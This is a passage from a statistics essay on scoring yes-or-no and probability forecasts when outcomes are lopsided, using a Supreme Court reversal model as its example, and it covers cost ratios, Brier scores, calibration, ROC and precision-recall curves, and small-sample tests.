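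In the biopsy example, the prediction model has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2 or 3%, where biopsying everyone is slightly better. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a high-grade cancer. Readers need only look at the part of the curve that includes their own threshold.

A full decision curve for the OT2024 test would require the model's probability for each of the 56 cases, because the model's binary forecasts change with the threshold. Without those probabilities, a reader can only change the exchange rate and keep the published forecasts fixed, as in the calculation above.

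### Averaging over unknown costs

Someone who publishes a forecast usually doesn't know the costs its users will face. One solution is to average the cost of errors over a range of possible ratios. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that the result depends on how much weight each ratio gets and how users set their thresholds.

Scale the costs so that $C_{\text{false}} = c$ and $C_{\text{miss}} = 1-c$, which makes $c$ the best threshold. If the yes-or-no forecasts stay fixed, the average cost per case is

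$$\frac{c \times FP + (1-c) \times FN}{n}$$

The cost is linear in $c$, so averaging it evenly over a range gives the cost at the midpoint. For the full range from 0 to 1, the midpoint is 0.5, where both errors cost the same, so the average gives the same ranking as accuracy. Over the range from 0.7 to 0.9, "always reverse" has a lower average cost than Stiglitz's model.

Probability forecasts are more useful here because each user can apply a different threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* to argue that evaluation should start from the decisions people will make with a forecast. They show that common scores correspond to different assumptions about costs, with accuracy corresponding to equal costs. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome coded as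 0 or 1, corresponds to an even average over all values of $c$. (With the costs they define, the average is half the Brier score, but this doesn't affect rankings.) *Log loss*, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, gives extra weight to very uneven costs.

Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary forecasts used accuracy. At the third, on health, the most common measure was based on ranking cases by risk. Fewer than 15% used scores such as the Brier score. Flores and colleagues consider this a mismatch, because in most real uses the decisions are independent and the right threshold is uncertain. The survey shows which scores researchers report, but not how often a different score would have changed their conclusions.

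Medical statisticians pointed out in 2017 that averaging over all costs includes cost ratios no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues therefore average only over a plausible range. They test this on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may prescribe the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, and recommended thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which the researchers had adjusted to a 2% threshold, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But within the recommended range, its average cost was about 18% lower than that of the other models.

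As expected, a model adjusted to 2% does well near 2%. But the example shows that averaging over irrelevant costs can lead a hospital to reject the model that would serve it best. Someone still has to choose the range. The method also assumes that users treat the probabilities as correct and set their thresholds accordingly, and that the base rate doesn't change.

### Objections to stating costs

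Costs are often hard to state. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* even says that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But a user needs only the ratio of profit to loss, and *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests estimating it by asking about common medical practice. Vickers and colleagues add that anyone who can't say whether a 40% risk is high enough to act on can't use the prediction anyway.

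Choosing a forecast can require knowing how much worse one error is than the other. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, is therefore too optimistic in writing that it is enough to know which error is more important to avoid. On the OT2024 cases, a litigant who knows only that a missed affirmance is worse than a wrong "affirm" call can rule out "always reverse". To choose between the model and "always affirm", the litigant must also know whether a missed affirmance is more than 4.9 times as bad, though a rough estimate will often settle that.

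Costs also differ between users. Two companies with identical judgments but offers of 1 million and 9 million should act differently on the same forecast, and they may care about more than money. Trueman reports that some lawyers whose decisions to go to trial were errors by Kiser and colleagues' measure would try the same cases again, because they define success differently. A single published cost figure can't suit all these users, but each can calculate their own from the four counts.

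The most serious objection is that a forecaster can choose costs that make the forecast look good. If a miss costs five times as much as a wrong call, "always affirm" costs 41 units on the OT2024 cases and Stiglitz's model costs 42. If a wrong call costs four times as much as a miss, "always reverse" costs 15 units and the model costs 16. The model does best when a miss costs about 2.7 times as much as a wrong call, where it saves 42% compared with either constant forecast. To prevent this, forecasters can fix the ratio before the outcomes are known and justify it by the decision the forecast is meant to inform. They can also publish the full range of ratios at which the forecast costs less than both constant forecasts.

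### The costs implied by F1 and balanced accuracy

Every score weighs one kind of error against the other, even when it leaves costs out. In the OT2024 test, one more missed affirmance lowers recall for affirmances by 1/15, and one more wrong "affirm" call lowers recall for reversals by 1/41. Balanced accuracy averages the two recalls, so a miss counts as much as 41/15, or 2.7, wrong "affirm" calls. The model's saving is largest at this ratio, where it is 42% and equals the model's Peirce score.

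If $p$ is now the base rate of the positive class, balanced accuracy and the Peirce score treat a miss as $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as a false positive. Smits derives this for Youden's index, the medical name for the Peirce score, and shows that the threshold that maximizes the index can differ from the one chosen by a user whose weights for the two errors are fixed. In one of his examples, a missed patient counts as much as three false alarms when 25% of patients have the disease, but a false alarm counts as much as three missed patients when 75% have it. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist caring less about a missed lung cancer in one group of patients just because the disease is more common there.

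Youden wrote in 1950 that his index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable, and *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* repeats this. The index does give the two error rates equal weight, but it gives individual errors equal weight only when the base rate is 50%. Smits accepts that the index can suit screening for a rare disease, where a false alarm leads only to a visit to the doctor.

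F1 implies a ratio that depends on the forecaster's own score. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, prove that if the best achievable F1 is $F$, maximising F1 is the same as minimising total cost when

$$C_{\text{miss}} = 1 - \frac{F}{2} \qquad C_{\text{false}} = \frac{F}{2}$$

The same ratio applies when comparing any two forecasters with an F1 of $F$ on the same cases. Stiglitz's model has an F1 of 0.58, so one miss counts as much as 2.4 wrong "affirm" calls. A forecaster who missed only one affirmance but made 19 wrong "affirm" calls would have the same F1, despite making 20 errors to the model's 10.

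*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1. This threshold never exceeds 50%, so F1 is a poor choice for anyone who considers a false positive worse than a miss. The threshold also falls as the forecaster's skill falls. Someone who can't tell the cases apart at all gets the highest expected F1 by predicting the positive class every time, however rare it is.

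The threshold for one case even depends on the other cases in the set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a 10% probability should get a positive forecast if it has the highest probability in its set. In a large set where every other case has a probability of 50%, the threshold is about 33%, so the same case should get a negative forecast. But a litigant's costs from a wrong forecast don't depend on which other cases the Court accepted that term.

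The table shows how many false positives count as much as one miss under each score. For the F scores, this number varies with the score itself, so the table gives its value at the forecaster's own score.

| Score | Stiglitz's model, OT2024 | Finley, 1884 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| $F_{0.5}$ | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| F1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| $F_2$ | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Balanced accuracy or Peirce score | 2.7 | 54 |

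Finley's forecasts have a lower total loss than "never a tornado" when a miss counts more than 2.6 times as much as a false alarm. Accuracy is the only score in the table with a ratio below 2.6, and the only one on which "never a tornado" beats him.

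## Scoring probabilities and rankings

A forecaster who gives a ruling a 51% chance of reversal and one who gives it a 99% chance both predict "reverse". Both get the same score on any metric based on yes-or-no forecasts, although the first is almost undecided and the second almost certain.

Converting probabilities to yes-or-no forecasts can hide all of a forecaster's skill when one outcome dominates. Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance of reversal in 60 of 100 cases and a 55% chance in the other 40, and the Court reverses 51 of the first group and 22 of the second. Every forecast becomes "reverse", so 73 are right, the same number as if the forecaster had always predicted reversal. But the Court affirmed 45% of the second group and only 15% of the first. A company defending a $10 million judgment that would be worth nothing after a reversal could value it at $4.5 million if its case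 were in the second group and $1.5 million if it were in the first.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score and the log score, or log loss, use the probabilities directly. Let $f$ be the stated chance of reversal and $o$ the outcome, coded as 1 for a reversal and 0 for an affirmance. The log score averages minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. For $N$ forecasts,

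$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2 \qquad \text{log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(\text{probability given to outcome } i)$$

Lower is better for both.

| Stated chance of reversal | Brier, if reversed | Brier, if affirmed | Log, if reversed | Log, if affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 73% | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

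The loss on one forecast can't exceed 1 under the Brier score, but it has no limit under the log score. A single wrong forecast of 100% makes a forecaster's log score infinite, however good the other forecasts are. The log score also separates small probabilities more sharply. If a tornado strikes after a forecast of 0.1% instead of 1%, the Brier loss rises only from 0.98 to 0.998, while the log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

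Under both scores, forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating the probability they believe. The table shows the expected loss for a forecaster who believes that a ruling has a 70% chance of reversal but considers stating a different probability. It also includes two other measures, the absolute gap between probability and outcome, and the error rate after converting the probability to a yes-or-no forecast.

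| Stated chance | Brier | Log | Absolute gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.246 | 0.685 | 0.496 | 0.30 |
| 70% (honest) | **0.210** | **0.611** | 0.420 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.340 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.304 | 0.30 |

For a belief $q$ and a stated probability $f$, the expected Brier loss is $q(1-q) + (f-q)^2$. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when $f = q$. The expected absolute error, by contrast, keeps shrinking as the forecaster moves $f$ from $q$ toward whichever of 0 or 1 is closer.

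Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a measure *strictly proper* if only the correct probabilities give the best expected score, as with the Brier and log scores. With a *semi-proper* measure, other probabilities can tie with the correct ones. For example, if the correct probability is 70%, forecasts of 51% and 99% have the same expected error rate at a 50% threshold as a forecast of 70%. An *improper* measure, such as the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, can give the wrong probabilities a better expected score than the correct ones.

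### The reference forecast matters here too

Stiglitz's model, which estimates each justice's chance of voting to reverse, had a Brier score of 0.17 on the 501 votes of October Term 2024. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster certain that every justice would always vote to reverse.

Certainty is a poor reference, because nobody who knew that a third of votes are to affirm would state it. A forecaster who gave every vote the base rate $p$ would have a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. With 328 of 501 votes to reverse, that is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.23. The *Brier skill score* is the share by which a forecast reduces the reference's score:

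$$\text{Brier skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the forecast}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}$$

| | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Brier score, certain of reversal | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Brier score, 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, base rate every time | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Brier score, Stiglitz's model | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Model's skill against certainty | 51% | 40% |
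| Model's skill against the base rate | 25% | 18% |

The model's skill on votes is therefore about a quarter, not a half. Measured against the base rate, the model did worse on cases, with a skill between 16% and 21%. The published scores are too rounded to narrow that range. Stiglitz reads the model's lower score on cases as a sign of a slightly closer match between probabilities and outcomes, but cases were more lopsided than votes, so the reference score fell by more than the model's did.

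The Brier score equals the error rate only when every forecast is 0% or 100%, although Beddar-Wiesing and colleagues write that the error rate is also known as the Brier score in the binary case. If each of the model's yes-or-no forecasts had been scored as 0% or 100%, its Brier scores would have equalled its error rates, 0.26 for votes and 0.18 for cases. Using probabilities instead improved the Brier score much more for votes than for cases.

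The reference score falls quickly as outcomes become more lopsided. It is 0.25 at an even split, 0.09 at 90/10 and 0.018 in Finley's tornado data. (Van Calster and colleagues print 0.09 for a base rate of 1%, but that is the value for 10%.) In Finley's data, a Brier score of 0.02 would be worse than the score from giving every district in 1884 a 1.8% chance of a tornado, even though it is far below the usual benchmark of 0.25.

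These reference scores rely on hindsight, so a fair reference takes its base rate from earlier terms. If the earlier rate was $b$ and the rate turns out to be $p$, the reference's score rises by $(b-p)^2$. For OT2024, the score stays at 0.20 when the base rate is 72%, the share of plainly decided cases the Court reversed from OT2015 to OT2023. The difference is larger for OT2021, when reversals jumped to 82%. A forecaster using the 71% rate of the previous six terms would have scored 0.161, against 0.149 with hindsight. Someone who scored 0.150 that term would have a skill of 7% against the reference based on earlier terms and −1% against the one based on hindsight.

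### Calibration and its small-sample problem

Stiglitz measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, with the *expected calibration error*. He sorts the forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the actual share of votes to reverse. He then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. The result for votes is 0.058, or about six percentage points, which Stiglitz places within the range for well-calibrated models.

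Fifty-six cases are too few for ten bins. Stiglitz aims for about 20 cases per bin, which allows at most three bins, and gets an error of 0.09. He acknowledges that the result depends on the number of bins and prefers the Brier score for comparing cases with votes.

Chance alone produces errors of about this size. In a bin of 20 cases with a 70% chance of reversal, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects 14 reversals but would often see 12 or 16, a gap of ten points. With $K$ bins, $N$ independent forecasts and a Brier score of $B$, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's average calibration error can be roughly as high as

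$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{K B}{N}}$$

This gives 0.07 for the 56 cases in three bins and 0.14 in ten. For the 501 votes in ten bins it gives 0.05, but the true value is probably higher because votes in the same case tend to be correlated. The published errors of 0.09 and 0.058 are therefore compatible with good calibration, but 56 cases are too few to distinguish good calibration from moderately bad calibration.

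Statistical tests don't solve the problem. Van Calster and colleagues warn that in a small sample a test often fails to detect poor calibration, and that researchers then present the result as evidence of good calibration. They prefer a plot of stated probabilities against observed frequencies, with confidence intervals. A cruder check, which needs no bins, is to add up the stated probabilities to get the number of reversals the forecaster expected, then compare it with the number that occurred.

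Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell cases apart. Someone who gives every case a 73% chance of reversal is perfectly calibrated if the Court reverses 73% of them. The invented forecaster who said 85% for some cases and 55% for others is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.176 rather than 0.197. That is a skill of 11% relative to the constant forecast, all of it from separating the safer rulings from the riskier ones.

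### Question sets where most answers are "no"

Forecasting tournaments ask questions such as whether a company will go bankrupt by a certain date. If most answers turn out to be "no", a forecaster can get an impressive Brier score by giving every event a low probability.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 language models, all since superseded, on 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and on 130 later ones. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 on the main set. All but one of the models scored below 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every time, and Lu counts anything above that as worse than random.

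The paper breaks down the questions by topic but not by answer, so readers can't calculate the base-rate reference. The next table shows how much o3's skill would depend on that reference.

| Share of answers that were "yes" | Score of the base-rate forecast | o3's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 46% |
| 35% | 0.228 | 41% |
| 25% | 0.188 | 28% |
| 16% | 0.134 | −1% |
| 10% | 0.090 | −50% |

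If a quarter of the answers were "yes", six of the 12 models would have done worse than a forecaster who said 25% every time.

Some of the questions lean towards "no" because of how they are written. Lu notes that the economic ones often ask about several ranges of a single number, such as whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. Only one of the three answers can be "yes".

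An uneven split can also distort comparisons between question sets. A forecaster with 40% skill gets a Brier score of 0.150 on an evenly split set but 0.126 when 30% of the answers are "yes". Lu compares o3's score with human crowds' scores of 0.149 and 0.121 from two other studies, but warns that Brier scores from different questions aren't directly comparable. A change of split alone could produce a gap about as large as the one between the two crowds.

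Lopsided questions make the *median* loss especially misleading. Lu compares ten expert forecasters' median loss over 157 questions, 0.0225, with o3's mean loss over the full set, 0.135, and concludes that the experts did far better. The experts' mean loss was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's. A forecaster who said 15% to everything would also have a median loss of 0.0225 (0.15²) on any set where most answers were "no", because the median doesn't depend on how large the losses on the "yes" questions were. The experts answered only some of the questions, and the difference in means is about the size that chance would produce, so these figures don't show who forecast better.

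Tournament organisers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the share of "yes" answers and the score of a forecast that always uses the base rate from earlier rounds.

### Two curves from ten cases

Other scores ignore the size of the probabilities and use only the order in which they rank the cases. Suppose a forecaster gives ten cases the chances of affirmance below, and the Court affirms three of the cases. Affirmance is again the positive class. Each time the threshold is lowered past another case, the forecast for that case becomes "affirm".

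| Chance of affirmance, used as threshold | Outcome of that case | Affirmances caught | False positives | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Affirmed | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 65% | Reversed | 1 | 1 | 33% | 14% | 50% |
| 55% | Affirmed | 2 | 1 | 67% | 14% | 67% |
| 45% | Reversed | 2 | 2 | 67% | 29% | 50% |
| 35% | Reversed | 2 | 3 | 67% | 43% | 40% |
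| 30% | Affirmed | 3 | 3 | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| 25% | Reversed | 3 | 4 | 100% | 57% | 43% |
| 20% | Reversed | 3 | 5 | 100% | 71% | 38% |
| 10% | Reversed | 3 | 6 | 100% | 86% | 33% |
| 5% | Reversed | 3 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve, plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen affirmance was given a higher forecast probability of affirmance than a randomly chosen reversal. The forecaster ranks 17 of the 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs correctly, so the area is 17/21, or 0.81. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1.

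The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall. *Average precision*, a common estimate of the area under the curve, is the average of the precision values at the rows where the forecaster catches another affirmance. Here it is (100% + 67% + 50%)/3, or 0.72. A random ranking gives roughly the base rate, 0.30.

Neither area measures calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then appear safe.

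### The dispute over ROC curves and imbalance

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC curves can mislead readers when positives are rare. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one point on a classifier's ROC curve, recall was 50% and the false positive rate was 16%. With 1,000 negatives, this meant 500 true positives and 160 false positives, a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, there were 1,600 false positives, and precision fell to about 25%. The ROC curve was the same in both cases, but the precision-recall curve was much lower with 10,000 negatives.

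They found a similar contrast with real software for locating genes that make microRNA, a short RNA molecule. In one test, only 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. RNAmicro had an ROC area of 0.886 and a precision-recall area of 0.054, while MiRFinder had areas of 0.772 and 0.106, so RNAmicro ranked higher on the first measure and MiRFinder on the second. A reader who saw only RNAmicro's ROC area could easily expect its top candidates to be mostly real.

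Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that an ROC curve isn't inflated just because it stays the same when the base rate changes. The curve describes how well a classifier separates the two classes, and anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from a point on it. They simulated three classifiers with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50% of the data. Each classifier's ROC area stayed the same across these levels, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the base rate from the precision-recall areas, or dividing them by it, didn't make them comparable.

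How the imbalance arises also matters. Richardson and colleagues distinguish adding typical negatives from adding easy ones. The ten invented cases show the difference.

| Set of cases | Affirmed / reversed | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 3 / 7 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Each reversal repeated ten times | 3 / 70 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 63 reversals added, each with a 1% chance of affirmance | 3 / 70 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

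Adding typical negatives lowers average precision but doesn't change the ROC area. Adding easy negatives raises the ROC area and leaves average precision unchanged, so an ROC area of 0.98 may be a poor measure of performance on the hard cases. Someone forecasting Supreme Court reversals could raise the ROC area this way by scoring all of the thousands of petitions the Court receives, if most of those it refuses are easy to spot. Richardson and colleagues treat this as a change in the difficulty of the task, not an effect of imbalance. They are correct, but a reader who sees only the ROC area can't tell the two apart.

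In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a mistake as two neighbouring cases ranked in the wrong order. They prove that correcting any such mistake raises the ROC area by the same amount. The precision-recall area rises more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking.

The ten cases contain two mistakes of this kind. Swapping the cases at 65% and 55% raises the ROC area from 0.81 to 0.86, and so does swapping those at 35% and 30%. Average precision rises by 0.11 for the first swap but only 0.03 for the second. A law firm that can prepare for only two or three affirmances would care more about the first swap, whatever the base rate. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the ranking, and that precision-recall is suitable when false positives do a lot of harm.

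They also object that precision-recall area can be unfair. When a ranking covers two groups and positives are much rarer in one, the correction that raises the area most tends to be in the group with more frequent positives. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by precision-recall area mainly improved the ranking of the 5% group, and in one version it worsened the ranking of the 1% group. Tests on four real datasets showed the same pattern where the groups' base rates differed widely, but gave mixed results where they were closer.

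Saito and Rehmsmeier's strongest point is therefore that readers may take a low false positive rate to mean that most positive forecasts are right. Their argument about imbalance is weaker. Two of their simulated classifiers had the same ROC area, 0.8, although one was much better at the top of the ranking. The same was true in the evenly split data, so imbalance can't have caused the areas to match.

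The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Richardson and colleagues accept that precision-recall curves are "highly informative" for comparing classifiers on the same dataset, which is usually what Saito and Rehmsmeier were doing. The ROC area is safer for comparisons between datasets with different base rates, such as terms or courts, if the cases are about equally difficult.

For users who care only about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues recommend measuring only the area under the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below 10%. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial areas because the cut-off isn't based on how serious each kind of error is. The 10% limit is also too high for one of Richardson and colleagues' own examples, a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. If nearly all are negatives, a 10% false positive rate means almost 10,000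 false positives. Precision among the top 100 would directly measure the share of tested antibodies that are positives.

Researchers still disagree about using ROC area when one outcome dominates. Beddar-Wiesing and colleagues' 2025 survey lists it among the measures for balanced data, while Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds" for calling it misleading.

### An assessment of 32 measures

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for medical models that predict binary outcomes. They checked whether each measure was at least semi-proper and whether it had a single purpose, either describing statistical performance or evaluating the consequences of decisions with explicit costs. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

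They consider accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and MCC improper at most thresholds that doctors would use. With F1, for example, a forecaster held to a 50% threshold can often raise the expected score by overstating the chance of the rare outcome, because F1 is usually highest at a lower threshold. They fault the area under the precision-recall curve for ignoring true negatives, which amounts to an unstated judgement about how much each kind of error matters.

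They illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, it ranked the tumours well, with an ROC area of 0.91, but its probabilities were too low, and 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. When the researchers adjusted the probabilities to fit the outcomes, every strictly proper measure improved, but most of the summary scores based on yes-or-no forecasts got worse at the recommended threshold of 10%.

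Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting four things:

- the ROC area
- a calibration plot
- a measure of usefulness for decisions, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the probabilities given to each outcome group

The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025), also recommends net benefit and the plot of probabilities. Andrew Vickers, who co-wrote it, helped to develop net benefit.

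This advice has limits for court forecasts. About half of the tumours were malignant, so the example doesn't show how the four items behave when the positive class is rare. All four require probabilities, so if a commentator publishes only "affirm" or "reverse", a scorer can use only the confusion matrix and the measures calculated from it. For a single Supreme Court term, a forecaster could cover all four items by publishing the 60 or so probabilities beside the outcomes, since readers could then calculate everything else.

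### Why rebalanced training data distorts probabilities

Developers often make the two outcomes equally common in the training data by dropping common cases, copying rare ones or generating artificial rare ones. The model then predicts probabilities as if the rare outcome happened half the time.

Balancing the training data multiplies the odds that an ideal model gives to the rare outcome by $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is that outcome's true base rate. With 27% affirmances, the factor is 2.7, so a case with a true 27% chance of affirmance gets 50%, and one with a 10% chance gets 23%. With a base rate of 2%, the factor is 49, and a true 10% chance becomes 84%. The order of the cases doesn't change, so the ROC area doesn't reveal the inflated probabilities. Agrawal and colleagues copied reversals to balance their circuit court data, so any probabilities from that model would overstate the chance of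 reversal unless corrected.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured the effect of balancing the training data, using ten medical datasets covering about 606,000 patients. They trained several kinds of model on the original data and on data balanced in three ways, then tested every model on data with the original class proportions. Balancing didn't improve the ranking. ROC areas fell by 0.002 to 0.01 on average, and Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In one dataset, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, so giving everyone a 4% risk would score 0.038. With a rise of even 0.029, any model that wasn't nearly perfect would score worse than that constant forecast.

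Developers use balancing because it raises recall for the rare outcome at a 50% threshold, but changing the threshold, as Elkan suggests, can often do the same without distorting the probabilities. In theory, a developer could also undo the distortion afterwards by dividing the odds by the same factor. But Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which standard corrections didn't fully remove it, perhaps because dropping cases loses information and copying them makes a model more likely to memorise details.

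## Small samples and years with different base rates

Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 7 of the 15 affirmances in October Term 2024, a recall of 47%. Two more correct predictions would have raised recall to 60%, and two fewer would have lowered it to 33%. A Supreme Court term has only about 55 to 60 decided cases, so a handful of rulings can move any score calculated from it. Combining terms gives a larger sample, but base rates differ between terms, which can make a model look skilled when it isn't.

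### The rare outcome sets the sample size

A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If someone repeated the test many times, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true value, here the score the model would reach over a very large number of similar cases. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, most textbooks teach the standard interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. The *Wilson interval* is more reliable in small samples. With $z = 1.96$, it runs between

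$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Measure, OT2024 | Count | Score | Wilson interval | Standard interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for affirmances | 7 of 15 | 47% | 25% to 70% | 21% to 72% |
| Precision of "affirm" forecasts | 7 of 9 | 78% | 45% to 94% | 51% to 105% |
| Recall for reversals | 39 of 41 | 95% | 84% to 99% | 89% to 102% |
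| Accuracy | 46 of 56 | 82% | 70% to 90% | 72% to 92% |
| Recall for affirmances in economic cases | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 49% | 0% to 0% |

The standard interval gives impossible values in two rows and false certainty in the last. It can also miss the true value too often, which is harder to see. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 15 cases and a true share of 50%, the interval contains the true value only 88% of the time. The figure is 95% with 17 cases but 92% with 40, so adding cases doesn't reliably help. The researchers recommend the Wilson interval, or the similar Jeffreys interval, for samples of 40 or fewer.

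Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same problem in simulated tests of language models. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. To estimate the uncertainty in F1, which isn't a simple proportion, they start by treating every mix of the four cells of the confusion matrix as equally plausible, update that with the observed counts, and measure how widely F1 varies. For Stiglitz's model, which has an F1 of 0.58 for affirmances, this method gives a range of 0.34 to 0.76. That range includes the 0.42 that "always affirm" scores.

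The 15 affirmances matter far more to these ranges than the 56 cases do. Stephenson gives a formula for the standard error of the Peirce score (recall minus the false positive rate), which is the typical size of its sampling error. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false positive rate, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of rare and dominant outcomes, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n_1}+\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

For Finley's tornado forecasts this is 0.07, and nearly all of it comes from the 51 tornadoes rather than the 2,752 cases without one. For Stiglitz's model it is 0.133, and ten times as many reversals would lower it only to 0.129. To estimate recall for affirmances to within about ten percentage points, a scorer needs roughly 95 affirmances, which would take more than six terms to accumulate.

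### Testing a lead over a constant forecast

The uncertainty range around the model's 82% accuracy includes the 73% accuracy of "always reverse". A paired test is a better test of the model's lead than this comparison, because it accounts for the fact that both forecasts faced the same cases and mostly agreed.

| | "Always reverse" right | "Always reverse" wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 39 | 7 |
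| **Model wrong** | 2 | 8 |

In 47 cases the two forecasts were both right or both wrong, so those cases can't show which is better. The forecasts disagreed in the other nine, where the model predicted "affirm". *McNemar's test* calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either forecast, like a coin toss. Of the 512 possible sequences of nine tosses, 36 have seven heads, 9 have eight and 1 has nine, so the probability of seven or more heads is 46/512, or about 0.09. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large leads for "always reverse", gives 0.18.

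This exact version of the test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. With 35 to 60 pairs, the rate averaged only about 2%, although the test was meant to allow up to 5%. They prefer the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and had a false-alarm rate that never exceeded 5%. For the model, it gives a p-value of 0.055 one-sided and 0.11 two-sided, so the lead is suggestive but could easily be luck. If a second term produced the same split, the model would be right in 14 of 18 disagreements, and the exact one-sided p-value would fall to 0.015.

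When one of the two forecasts is constant, the paired test depends only on the precision of the rare-outcome calls. Briggs and Ruppert (2003), in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, test whether that precision exceeds one half or, if one error is worse than the other, the user's threshold. The threshold is one third for a litigant who considers a missed affirmance twice as bad as a wrong "affirm" call. If only a third of the model's "affirm" forecasts were right in the long run, it would get seven or more of nine right less than 1% of the time. The same nine forecasts are much stronger evidence for this litigant than for someone who cares only about accuracy.

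They are also strong evidence that the model has some ability to distinguish affirmances from reversals. Someone who assigned nine "affirm" labels to the 56 cases at random would get seven or more right less than once in 1,000 tries. But a forecaster can easily pass this test without beating the constant forecast, as Finley did.

A confusion matrix is enough for a paired test against a constant forecast, but a paired test between two real forecasters requires more than their matrices. The version of Stiglitz's model without oral argument data got 40 cases right, six fewer than the main model. If the main model was right wherever the other was, only six cases separate them, and the one-sided probability is 0.016. But the matrices are also consistent with the main model alone being right in 11 cases and the other alone in 5, which gives 0.105. Calculating the actual probability requires a case-by-case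 list of each model's forecasts.

### Cases and votes that move together

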